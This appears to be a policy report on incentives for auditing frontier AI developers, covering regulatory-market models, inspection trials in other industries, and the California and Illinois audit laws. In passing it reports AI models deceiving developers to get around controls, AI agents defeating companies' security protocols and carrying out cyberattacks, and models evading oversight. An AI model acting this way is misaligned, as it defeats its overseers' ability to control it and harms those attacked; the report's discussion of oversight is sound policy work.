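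Bova and colleagues then let populations of 50 regulators and 50 companies learn by copying their more successful peers. With bounties, companies behaved almost as they would have with no regulatory market. Vigilant pay deterred much but not all of the unsafe behavior in the dilemma zone. Once companies were working safely, regulators could save money by checking less, as the first row of the table shows, and unsafe work could then return. Where companies were always unsafe, a payment of 1.2 was too small to make high quality worthwhile, and on the table's numbers it would have to exceed about 2.8.

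Bova and colleagues advise against paying that much in most cases. A high payment would keep regulators checking where the risk is low, and would slow companies that society would prefer to let move fast. But their basic measure of society's interest is the sum of the companies' payoffs and leaves out everyone else. By that measure, a 50 percent risk of disaster is acceptable if it makes development four times as fast. When they add large harms to outsiders, excessive regulation is no longer an important concern and larger payments can be justified. This version fits frontier AI better, since harm to outsiders is the main reason to regulate it.

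The model also fits this industry poorly in assuming that 50 companies learn by imitating one another. A handful of frontier developers with legal and strategy departments probably plan further ahead than that, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. The case against bounties still holds, because a company that plans ahead and can see the regulator's quality will also behave well only when it has to.

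A more serious practical weakness of vigilant pay is that it depends on someone discovering what the regulator missed. The model assumes that the government always does. If it discovered only a quarter of the missed cases, a low-quality regulator would usually keep its pay, and *g* would have to exceed 4 instead of 1. The government could also make the regulator lose more than its fee, for example its license. Either way, the government needs people who understand frontier AI well enough to check the regulator's work. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this, and want private regulators to add to the government's own monitoring rather than replace it.

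Even without a planned bounty, a regulator would face the same incentives if its reputation, and so its future contracts, depended on how many violations it had reported. It might also exaggerate minor faults when it found no major ones.

### Rewards and watchful users

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, add the people who use AI systems. Users decide whether to adopt a system, developers decide whether to follow the safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. A regulator receives funding whenever a user adopts AI, whether or not it has done its job. Enforcement costs it *c*ᵣ, and punishing a violator costs a further *v*. If *x* is the share of users who adopt and *y* the share of developers who comply, the regulator's gain from enforcing is

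−*c*ᵣ − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*.

A regulator's net gain from enforcing is always negative, so regulators do better by not enforcing. Harsher penalties on developers cannot fix this, because the penalty is not in the formula for that gain. The result is the inspection game with *D* set to zero.

One remedy is to reward regulators for each violator they catch. With a reward *R*, the gain from enforcing becomes −*c*ᵣ + *x*(1 − *y*)(*R* − *v*). Suppose everyone adopts AI, *c*ᵣ and *v* are both 1, and *R* is 21. Regulators then gain from enforcing only while more than 5 percent of developers violate the rules, so the reward can reduce violations but gives regulators no incentive to eliminate them. This fits Alalawi and colleagues' finding that rewards produce some trustworthy development, provided the AI is not too risky for users.

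This reward is a bounty, which Bova and colleagues found almost useless. The results differ because the two models make different assumptions about what developers can see. In the three-group model, a developer does not know whether its own regulator enforces the rules, so a regulator that starts enforcing them still finds violators. In the race model, companies notice the better regulator and start complying before it can catch them. Frontier developers deal with their auditors for months and would probably notice how closely an auditor looked, so the race model's more pessimistic result is more relevant to them.

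The other remedy relies on users who know the regulators' reputations and refuse to use AI systems overseen by bad regulators. A regulator that cuts corners then loses its funding, so it has a reason to enforce the rules even when every developer complies. Users thus supply the incentive that the government supplies under vigilant pay. Alalawi and colleagues find that this leads to effective regulation and safer AI, as long as enforcement is not too expensive.

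Large business customers may be able to judge an auditor's record, but ordinary users mostly can't. Avoiding a model also doesn't protect other people from cyberattacks carried out with it. Watchful users therefore help most with faults that customers notice, and competition already gives developers some reason to fix those.

### A simulation with a regulator in it

Equations become hard to solve once a model includes more kinds of participants. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a computer simulation with six AI developers, an organization that tests their models, a regulator, four types of funder, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers. Each run covers 40 simulated months. Depending on the run, either language models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 or fixed rules make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator.

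The regulator can ask for voluntary pledges, publish warnings, require disclosures, order audits, impose sanctions and open emergency investigations. An audit reduces the developer's research efficiency by 15 percent for three months but cannot block a release. In one run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share after a critical incident. The regulator ordered an audit five months later, long after the developer had lost that share.

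The simulation does not settle whether such interventions work. When Dave and colleagues removed the regulator, the effects on market concentration were small or changed direction from run to run, and they drew no conclusion. In the rule-based runs, developers shift 2 percentage points of their budget into safety for each recent intervention, up to 6 points. But the programmers wrote that response into the rules, so it is an assumption, not evidence, that interventions and private safety spending are complements. The language models playing developers were not told directly about interventions and were exposed only to their effects. Dave and colleagues outline, but have not run, a study in which a regulator would verify a developer's promised safety spending and punish a broken promise.

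Dave and colleagues made a small comparison of what happens when the testing organization sells extra test attempts and early access to the developers it scores. In two pairs of runs with language models, the average share of budgets spent on safety fell by about 1 percentage point, and published scores drifted further from what customers experienced. Two pairs are too few to establish either effect. A real case also suggests that extra attempts can distort scores, though it offers no evidence about safety spending. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, and simulations that Dave and colleagues cite suggest that testing 20 versions raises the expected best score by about 50 points.

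### Who should choose and pay the auditor

In a regulatory market, the AI company chooses and pays its regulator, much as issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them before the 2008 financial crisis. Critics expect companies to choose lenient assessors and assessors to become lenient to win their business. Bova and colleagues partly agree, since they expect companies to pay more to regulators likely to judge them favorably. In their model, this would widen the profit gap that the payment for vigilance has to cover. If a lenient regulator could charge 3 more than a strict one, the required payment would rise from just above 1 to just above 4.

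Defenders of private assessment reply that governments lack the expertise and speed to do it themselves. AI methods change quickly, and companies may have built their business on a new capability by the time a government understands it. Competing assessors could develop new tests sooner. Some developers might prefer a strict assessor because customers would trust its certificate more. They have this incentive only where customers can tell strict assessors from lenient ones and care about the risk being assessed.

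The argument about expertise supports using private auditors, but it does not show that developers should choose them. A government could license several private auditors, assign one to each developer, and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested similar changes. Audit fees are tiny compared with a large developer's computing bill, so cost is not much of an obstacle. However, auditors who are assigned to developers don't need to win customers, so they lose any reward that competition gave them for inventing better methods. The government would have to supply that reward when it decides who gets the next contract.

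Public inspectors have incentives too. In comparing a regulatory market with direct government regulation, Bova and colleagues assume that the government has the same detection rate as a high-quality private regulator and always makes the effort to inspect. Under these assumptions, government regulation deters all unsafe behavior in the dilemma zone, but it also slows companies where speed is better in the model. A real agency may face a tight budget, political pressure, or staff who hope to work for the companies they inspect. A fixed salary keeps inspectors from being tempted to please a client, but it gives them no particular reason to inspect thoroughly.

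The choice can also differ between parts of an audit. In 2024, Merlin Stein and colleagues proposed a division of the work based on auditing regimes in nine industries. Public bodies would take part directly in the most safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight would do governance and security audits, which are well established elsewhere, and tests that need only ordinary use of the model. Their reasons include the severity of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of verifying developers' claims. Vigilant pay is also weakest where verification costs are high, because a government that cannot afford to verify a claim will seldom discover that a private auditor got it wrong. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need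 hundreds of public employees to do the public bodies' share of the work.

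## What inspection trials in other industries found

The models so far show how stricter checking could increase or reduce a developer's investment in safety, but not which happens in practice. No known trial has varied audit intensity among AI developers. The closest evidence comes from small workplaces in California, textile plants in India and paper mills across the United States, where researchers compared firms under stricter checking with firms under the usual kind. These firms have little in common with a frontier developer, and some of the findings apply to AI developers much better than others.

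### Random inspections in California

Inspectors usually go where an accident has just happened. Such workplaces tend to be dangerous to begin with, and their injury rates tend to fall after a spike whether or not anyone visits, so a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected firms is misleading. But from 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have picked but did not.

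Compared with the controls, the inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury claim costs. The published confidence intervals appear to be in logarithms. Converted to percentages, they show reductions of about 2 to 16 percent for injuries and 8 to 40 percent for costs, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Levine (2012), testimony to a US House subcommittee under the same title, added that the reduction in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

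The team found no sign that inspections hurt the businesses. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had disappeared, compared with 5.6 percent of the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimated effect on employment was a 2.7 percent increase, with an interval from −0.5 to 5.8 percent, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The interval for sales was wider, from −8.4 to 8.8 percent, so the team could have missed a loss of several percent.

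The team took its injury counts from insurance claims, not from the logs that firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find those logs incomplete and demand better ones, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if actual injuries do not. In the late 1980s, the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. A study that used developers' own incident reports to judge AI audits could have the same problem.

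The randomization was also incomplete. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its sample, so they built the control group by matching firms on industry, region and size. CLEAR, a US Department of Labor initiative that grades such research, therefore rates the paper's causal evidence as moderate. It notes in the study's favor that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

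Nobody measured what the firms changed. Levine mentions that they may have fixed the fault the inspector cited, learned something from the inspector, or just become more aware of safety. Only some of these changes would cost much money. The study therefore shows that inspections made workplaces safer, but not that they raised private safety investment. It also doesn't measure any effect the threat of a visit had on firms that were never inspected.

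Levine's estimate of the savings suggests that information played a part. Injury claims at these firms averaged $25,253 a year, so a 26 percent fall over five years is worth about $33,000. Adding indirect costs such as lost production, which he takes from a survey of business executives, raises the saving to between $98,000 and $197,000 per inspection. He does not subtract what the firms spent on improvements. If they spent less than they saved, they had been overlooking precautions that would have saved them money. Firms with an average of 34 employees could easily do that, whereas the developer in the single-company model at the start never overlooks a profitable precaution.

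### Auditors whom the plant does not choose

The pollution experiment in Gujarat tested what happens when a company no longer picks and pays its own auditor. In the usual system, each plant hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the results to the state regulator. Auditors could lose certification for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

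For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this system for about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements at the same spots, unannounced and typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000.

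Back-checks at plants still under the usual system showed that auditors had often understated pollution. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

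The new system cut this false reporting by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some distortion remained, since auditors under the new system still placed 39 percent of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

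About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the reductions. Those plants faced the greatest risk from accurate reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at least once at about a tenth of the plants.

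The trial by Duflo and colleagues is the nearest thing to a randomized test of whether public checks and private safeguards are complements, and the result favors that view. When the outside checks became more truthful, plants polluted less. Duflo and colleagues measured pollution, not spending on pollution control, and a plant can also pollute less by producing less. Still, the reduction must have required some private effort or sacrifice.

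The pay scheme also avoids the weakness of bounties in the race model. Auditors earned as much for correctly reporting a clean plant as for correctly reporting a dirty one, so they still had a reason to measure carefully once plants complied.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They argue that each change depends on the others to work. Without back-checks, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side for a good report. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, auditors would keep inventing readings.

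### More inspections, little effect

In the same state and period, the team also tested more frequent government inspections. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

In the working-paper version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) reported that plants assigned extra inspections were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those at five times the legal limit, and it reserved costly penalties largely for them. The paper estimated that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one.

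When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it focused on those it expected to be dirtiest. These might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. In simulations, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting. Better monitoring would have reduced emissions further, and truthful audits are one way to get that information.

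The extra inspections raised the chance of detection, but the fine stayed close to zero for most plants. The single-company model predicts a weak effect when the fine is that small.

Random inspections did work in California, perhaps because firms there had been inspected less recently. The Californian controls had gone at least two years without an inspection, whereas in Gujarat almost four in five of the plants that submitted reports in the audit experiment had been inspected in the previous year. A firm may learn more from its first inspection than from later ones. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two also covered different rules, penalties and industries.

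### Firms that already exceed the standard

The behavior of American paper mills contradicts the theory that companies already doing more than the law requires are unaffected by the standard or by fines for breaking it. Frontier developers may also already do more than a new law requires.

Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, tracked 251 large mills in 28 states between 1990 and 2004. Each month the mills reported how much oxygen-depleting organic matter and suspended solids they discharged into water. On average they discharged 38 percent of the permitted amount of organic matter and 31 percent of the permitted amount of solids, and about 1 percent of mills broke a limit in a typical month.

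When a state fined one mill, the other mills in that state cut their discharges of organic matter by about 6 percent and of solids by about 8 percent over the following year. Most of the reduction came from mills that were already within their limits. States issued only 39 fines, compared with 665 recorded breaches of the two limits, and the median fine was only $9,000. Shimshack and Ward think that mills treated a fine as a sign of how willing the regulator was to punish.

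Their explanation for the response of compliant mills begins with chance. Mills clean their wastewater partly with microorganisms, which are sensitive to temperature, acidity and much else, so a mill cannot fully control what it discharges. About half of the breaches for organic matter came from mills whose median discharge was less than half the limit. Suppose a mill aims for a discharge level *z*. Let *F*(*z*) be the fine it would expect if the regulator punished every breach, including accidental ones, and let *P* be the probability that the regulator punishes a given breach. The mill lowers *z* until the cost of a further small reduction equals

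*P* × *F*′(*z*),

the amount by which that reduction lowers the expected fine. A fine on a neighbor raises the mill's estimate of *P*, which makes a wider safety margin worth paying for even when *z* is well below the limit.

The data fit this account for organic matter, since mills at greater risk of an accidental breach responded more strongly. Solids seem to have fallen partly as a side effect of reducing organic matter, because the same treatment removes both.

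Shimshack and Ward found that inspections had no significant effect on discharges when they compared each mill with its own average. Shimshack and Ward (2005) had earlier found that an additional fine improved compliance substantially more than an additional inspection, and that non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Inspections still had a purpose, because the mills reported their own discharges and inspectors were there partly to keep those reports honest. The threat of jail for employees who falsified reports served the same purpose.

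These fines were not random, and states that issued them had more violations per mill than states that did not. Shimshack and Ward controlled for lasting differences between mills and for trends over time. When they randomly shuffled the record of fines among the mills, the effect disappeared. The evidence is good, but weaker than the evidence from the Gujarat experiments.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when American companies keep promises to regulate themselves, as AI developers promise to do in their safety frameworks. Companies were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot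 replace deterrent enforcement.

The result on surveillance suggests that public audits and private safety investment are complements. The result on threats need not contradict the evidence on fines, though it seems to. A fine punishes a company for breaking the law, whereas a threat can push a company into making a promise it never meant to keep.

Comparing companies that volunteer for a program with those that don't can also mislead. Levine's example is a federal scheme that recognizes workplaces with good safety programs. Its members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but a below-average injury rate is a condition of joining. Suppose 100 firms adopted the scheme's methods and the methods had no effect on injuries. Some firms would improve by luck, only those would get in, and the scheme would appear to work. Similarly, if AI developers that volunteer for strict audits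 later have fewer incidents, the audits may not be the reason.

### How much carries over to frontier AI

Trials can measure the effect of inspections on workplace injuries because injuries are common, but AI catastrophes are too rare to study this way. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a 9.4 percent fall in accidents takes roughly 1,600 accidents in each of two equal groups. Even if audits halved the number of catastrophes, detecting the difference would take about 50 catastrophes among unaudited developers. Researchers testing AI audits would have to count more frequent events, such as security breaches or failed safeguards, and assume that fewer of them means a lower risk of catastrophe.

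There are also too few developers for a trial like the one in Gujarat. Suppose a government chose three of six developers at random for stricter audits, and all three then did better than all of the others. That would happen by chance one time in 20, so even the strongest possible result would be borderline evidence. The other three might also change their behavior in response to the audits, as paper mills did when a neighbor paid a fine. Comparing the two groups would miss any improvement that both made.

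AI standards are immature, which limits what even an honest auditor can achieve. Gujarat had a numerical limit for particles and a standard way to measure them. There is no comparable limit or measurement for judging whether a safety framework keeps the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. A back-check shows whether two teams agree, but two teams that use the same poor test can agree on a wrong result. The Gujarat reform therefore supports the case for better compliance audits much more than the case for adequacy assessments. Levine points out that the California result also depended on the rules being worth enforcing. An AI regulator cannot yet assume that its rules are.

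| Finding | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| Inspections reduced injuries in California | Possibly for frequent, countable failures. There is no evidence for rare catastrophes, and a large developer has less to learn from an inspector than a firm of 34 people. |
| Inspections did no detectable harm to jobs or survival | No. A developer's main cost would be delay while rivals move ahead, which the study did not measure. |
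| Auditors told the truth more often under assignment, central pay and back-checks | Largely, for any claim that a second team can test again on the same version of a model. |
| Plants polluted less once audits were truthful | Only if a bad report has serious consequences for the developer. |
| Extra random inspections achieved little | The warning against counting visits holds. The problem of choosing which plants to visit mostly disappears, since a regulator can visit every developer, but it still has to choose what to examine inside each one. |
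| A fine on one firm made others more careful, including compliant ones | Probably, since a few close rivals would all hear of it. The rule must be one that a careful developer could still break by accident. |
| Surveillance helped companies keep their promises, and poor compliers often broke them | Plausible, but a handful of developers is too few to confirm it. |

The shortage of developers matters less if a trial compares claims instead of companies. A developer makes many claims about its safeguards, for example that a filter blocks a certain kind of request or that only certain staff can access a model's files. A regulator could pick some types of claim at random each year, announce that a second team would re-test those more often, and see whether they became more accurate than the rest. The developer might respond by moving staff from the other claims to these. The trial would then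 show how audits redirect safety work, but not whether the developer was doing more of it in total.

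## California and Illinois: from published safety plans to yearly audits

The mills and textile plants in the inspection trials had to meet government limits, whereas the first American laws on frontier AI let developers set most of their own. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. From 2028, Illinois will also require them to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. Such audits should discourage developers from breaking their commitments, but developers can also respond by committing to less in their frameworks.

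### Binding promises without an audit

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explains the law to developers' staff. The promises in a developer's published safety framework are legally binding, and a large developer that breaks one can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must cover subjects such as how the company assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside experts, and keeps people from stealing or altering the trained model. The law does not set a required level of safety for any of these.

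Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly: deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model or someone gains unauthorized access to its files, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. SB 53 would not require a report if a thief copied a model and nobody was hurt, so a low number of reports would be weak evidence that little had gone wrong.

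New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but requires a more detailed framework and gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report safety incidents.

SB 53 does not require an audit, so the state depends heavily on employees for inside information. The law protects risk-management staff who report a serious danger or a violation. An older California law protects any employee who reports a breach of state law, which now includes a company's failure to follow its own framework. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a complaint, explaining what the company has done about it.

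The Attorney General enforces California's law (Governor of California, 2025). Enforcement has so far produced little evidence about developers' behavior. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the suit as an attempt to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks by its AI agents. Because those attacks were already public, the case won't show whether the state can detect a broken promise before it causes harm.

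### Registered auditors and voluntary audits

In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors, though neither requires developers to hire one. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state before they sell audits of compliance with state law. SB 813 lets auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk earn a higher credential as independent verification organizations (IVOs).

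Auditors must register from January 2029. According to a legal briefing on the two laws (Mondaq, 2026), a registered auditor's report must cover the audit's scope, results and limitations; remedies for any deficiencies; and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign to the audit anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months.

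The bill's limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit became weaker as it progressed. An early version would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the final law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit, which would let an auditor join the developer once the audit ends.

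*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets IVOs take payment from the company they assess, at reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying extra for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different IVO next time. Neither California law requires any of the reforms from the Gujarat experiment, such as assigning auditors to companies and paying them centrally. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, CalMatters reported.

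SB 813 could help developers in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company was audited to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. An earlier version offered stronger protection, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a designated body had certified a developer's model, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

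The difference could decide whether an audit is worth buying. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and the developer sees a 1 percent chance of facing a $500 million claim. The audit pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of losing that case by at least 20 percentage points, since 0.01 × 0.2 × $500 million is $1 million. A presumption of reasonable care might lower it that much, but a fact that the court only has to consider might not. A report that listed faults the developer never fixed could help the other side.

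But stronger protection in court can weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. In the single-company model at the start, a developer with an expected private loss *L* of 40 removes 20 percent of faults. If an audit certificate lowered *L* to 30 and the auditor corrected nothing, the developer would remove only 15 percent. The final wording of SB 813 gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit, but it lets a court consider what a company did even if the company holds a certificate.

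### What California's experts recommended

Nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to speed them up. The order cites both attempts to create bioweapons with AI products and cases of AI agents defeating companies' security protocols. The state must now publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor registry by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

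The order also asked a group of experts whether the law should place IVOs on site at frontier developers. An annual auditor mostly sees records of past decisions, whereas an on-site evaluator could watch staff decide whether a model is ready for release. But she might come to depend on the goodwill of the people she works beside.

The recommendations came out on November 18, 2026. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) and CalMatters' report both list independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, which would be hard to do in one visit a year. Neither lists a requirement to place evaluators inside companies.

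The experts also want the state to license IVOs, revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting companies choose their auditors. One of the four experts, Gillian Hadfield, had let companies choose in her earlier proposal for regulatory markets.

Their proposal that the state set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow would probably affect developers' incentives the most. A developer could then no longer pass merely by following an undemanding framework. Other proposals would shorten the deadline for incident reports to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. None of these proposals is law. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will soon succeed Newsom.

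### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Most of it closely follows the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is an audit requirement, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call a significant step beyond the other two states' laws (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement begins in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

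The engrossed bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire a third party with experience in frontier AI safety for a yearly audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. Legislators may have changed some details before the governor signed the bill.

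The auditor must check whether the developer published a framework covering the required subjects, followed it, and released the required safety information with each new model. She also checks whether it sent the state regular summaries of its assessments of risk from using its models internally, and whether it made false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The required audit doesn't cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections of the bill. She may still see how the company responds to incidents, because its framework has to cover that.

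The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. For security, the developer can require her to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The bill requires her to follow generally accepted auditing standards but sets no minimum number of tests, interviews or hours. The result could be a limited AAL-1 audit or a deeper AAL-2 audit on the four-level scale of Brundage and colleagues.

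In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend ways to improve compliance. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. This assessment is the closest the report is required to come to measuring private safety investment. The bill does not make developers disclose how much compute, money or staff time they devote to safety, so the audits may show that a company kept its promises without revealing whether it increased its safety investment to do so.

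The report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It can remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow. The engrossed bill lets the developer keep these redactions even when officials ask for access, so officials might have to judge a serious finding without seeing all the evidence behind it.

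A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent an average of $3 million on computing and infrastructure about every hour and a half. The fine alone is unlikely to make such a company delay a valuable model. A published finding that the company broke its promises could cost it more, by putting off customers or helping someone who is suing it. Even small fines, though, changed behavior at the American paper mills.

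### When the company writes the standard

The mills could widen the margin below their limits only by discharging less, but an AI developer that writes its own limits can do so by promising less, which takes no extra staff or compute.

A simple model with invented numbers shows what this does to safety. A developer promises a safety level *m* and delivers a level *s*. Each unit of promised safety earns it 15 in goodwill from customers, recruits and officials. Each unit it delivers saves it 20 in accidents and lawsuits, and the total cost of delivery is 50*s*². For each unit by which it falls short of its promise, it expects to lose *f* through fines and bad publicity after an audit. Its payoff is

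15*m* + 20*s* − 50*s*² − *f*(*m* − *s*).

The developer has already promised 0.50 and would not promise more. It raises *s* until the marginal cost, 100*s*, equals 20 + *f*, or until it has delivered everything it promised.

| Case | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| No audit (*f* = 0) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Weak audit (*f* = 10) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Strict audit (*f* = 30), promise fixed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
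| Strict audit, developer free to promise less | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Strict audit, law requires a promise of at least 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Strict audit, each unit cut from the promise costs 10 in criticism | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Strict audit, promise too vague for the auditor to test | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Under the weak audit, the developer keeps its promise unchanged, because each unit of unmet promise brings a penalty of 10 but earns 15 in goodwill. Under the strict audit, the penalty exceeds the goodwill, so the developer cuts its promise to a level it is willing to deliver. The public loses much of the safety the strict audit could have achieved, but still gets more than it would without audits, 0.35 instead of 0.20. A weaker framework therefore does not by itself show that an audit has backfired, since it may just be a more accurate description of what the company was going to do.

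Vague wording does more damage. Auditors can easily use contracts and calendars to check a promise that an outside team will test every new model for at least three weeks, but a promise of "appropriate external testing" is almost impossible to break. If customers and officials give both promises equal credit, the developer keeps their goodwill and goes back to delivering 0.20. The audit would still find no violations, which might even reassure skeptics.

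The model leaves out how a company's own staff use its framework. A safety team that wants more compute or a later release date can point to a written promise, and it loses that argument if lawyers remove the promise before an audit. The company might then deliver less than it did before anyone audited it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. In the same article, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, argues for legal duties because without them a company can test its models with no real intention of finding problems.

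### Have developers weakened their frameworks?

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its unilateral promise to hold off on models it could not yet make safe. At first, this looks like the predicted dilution. If the company had gone ahead with such a model, an auditor using the old text would have reported a serious violation, while one using the new text might have found nothing wrong.

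The change came less than two months after SB 53 made frameworks binding. That timing fits the theory that developers weaken their promises once they become enforceable, but it fits other explanations equally well. Fortune attributed the change to pressure from rivals, which would have existed without the law. No state required an audit at the time, and Illinois did not enact its requirement until July. The maximum fine of $1 million was trivial compared with the cost of holding back a leading model. Fear of publicly breaking the law may have mattered more than the fine, but competition is a simpler explanation.

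Anthropic also postponed a training run for safety reasons under the weaker promise, as its October filing shows. This is only one decision, and the old policy might have led to longer or more frequent delays. Still, it is a reason not to measure private safety investment by a framework's text.

OpenAI has both a Frontier Governance Framework and an older Preparedness Framework. A developer with two such documents could make cautious promises in the one that serves as its legal framework and more ambitious ones in the other, which an auditor who tested only the first would miss. The Illinois definition gives the auditor some grounds to object, since it covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them. A new governance document also does not show that a law caused new safety work, because the company may only have written down what its staff already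 did.

Comparing how individual promises change would separate these causes better than comparing dates. If developers fear audits, they are likely to weaken or blur the promises that an auditor can easily check and leave the others alone. Fear of competitors would more likely lead them to weaken whatever slows down a release, even where no auditor could check it. If many promises became vaguer in late 2027, mostly in the clauses that Illinois auditors will start testing in January 2028, that would be much stronger evidence of dilution than anything so far.

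### What limits the dilution

The laws do limit how far a developer can weaken its framework. The engrossed Illinois bill lists ten subjects that every framework must address, so a developer cannot drop an awkward one altogether. The subjects include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the review of safeguards before release or extensive internal use, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

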